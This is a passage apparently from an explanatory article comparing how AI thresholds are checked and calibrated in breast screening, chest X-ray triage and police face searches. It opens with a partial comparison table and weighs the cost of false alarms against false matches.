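| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast screening | Within weeks of a recall, but up to two years after a missed cancer | Standard views, with some variation between machines and sites | The woman screened |
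| Chest X-rays | At no fixed time after a false all-clear | Standard technique, but very varied patients | The patient |
| Face searches | When a suspect can prove their innocence or police find the culprit, if ever | Light, angle and quality vary from one camera to the next | Possibly someone with no connection to the crime |

Breast screening programmes invite women back regularly, and cancer registries record the cancers that appear between screenings. A programme can therefore check its referral rule eventually, although a bad rule could do harm for two years first. Most chest X-ray patients have no scheduled second image, so a hospital that cleared X-rays automatically would depend on random audits like the imaging unit's to check those decisions.

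*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live trial of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in England's National Health Service. Although mammograms are fairly stable images, the new data differed enough from the earlier test data that the software's threshold needed recalibrating. Police have much less chance of calibrating a threshold this way, because no two cameras record a suspect under the same conditions and the database photograph may be years old.

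The harm done by a false alarm also differs between breast screening and police face searches. In screening, a false alarm leads to further tests, which usually show that the patient doesn't have cancer. A false match in a face search can lead to an arrest before anyone has established whether the match is correct, and the suspect may then have to find the evidence that clears them. A screening service can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, but a police force that set its threshold in the same way would regularly direct its investigators to innocent people.
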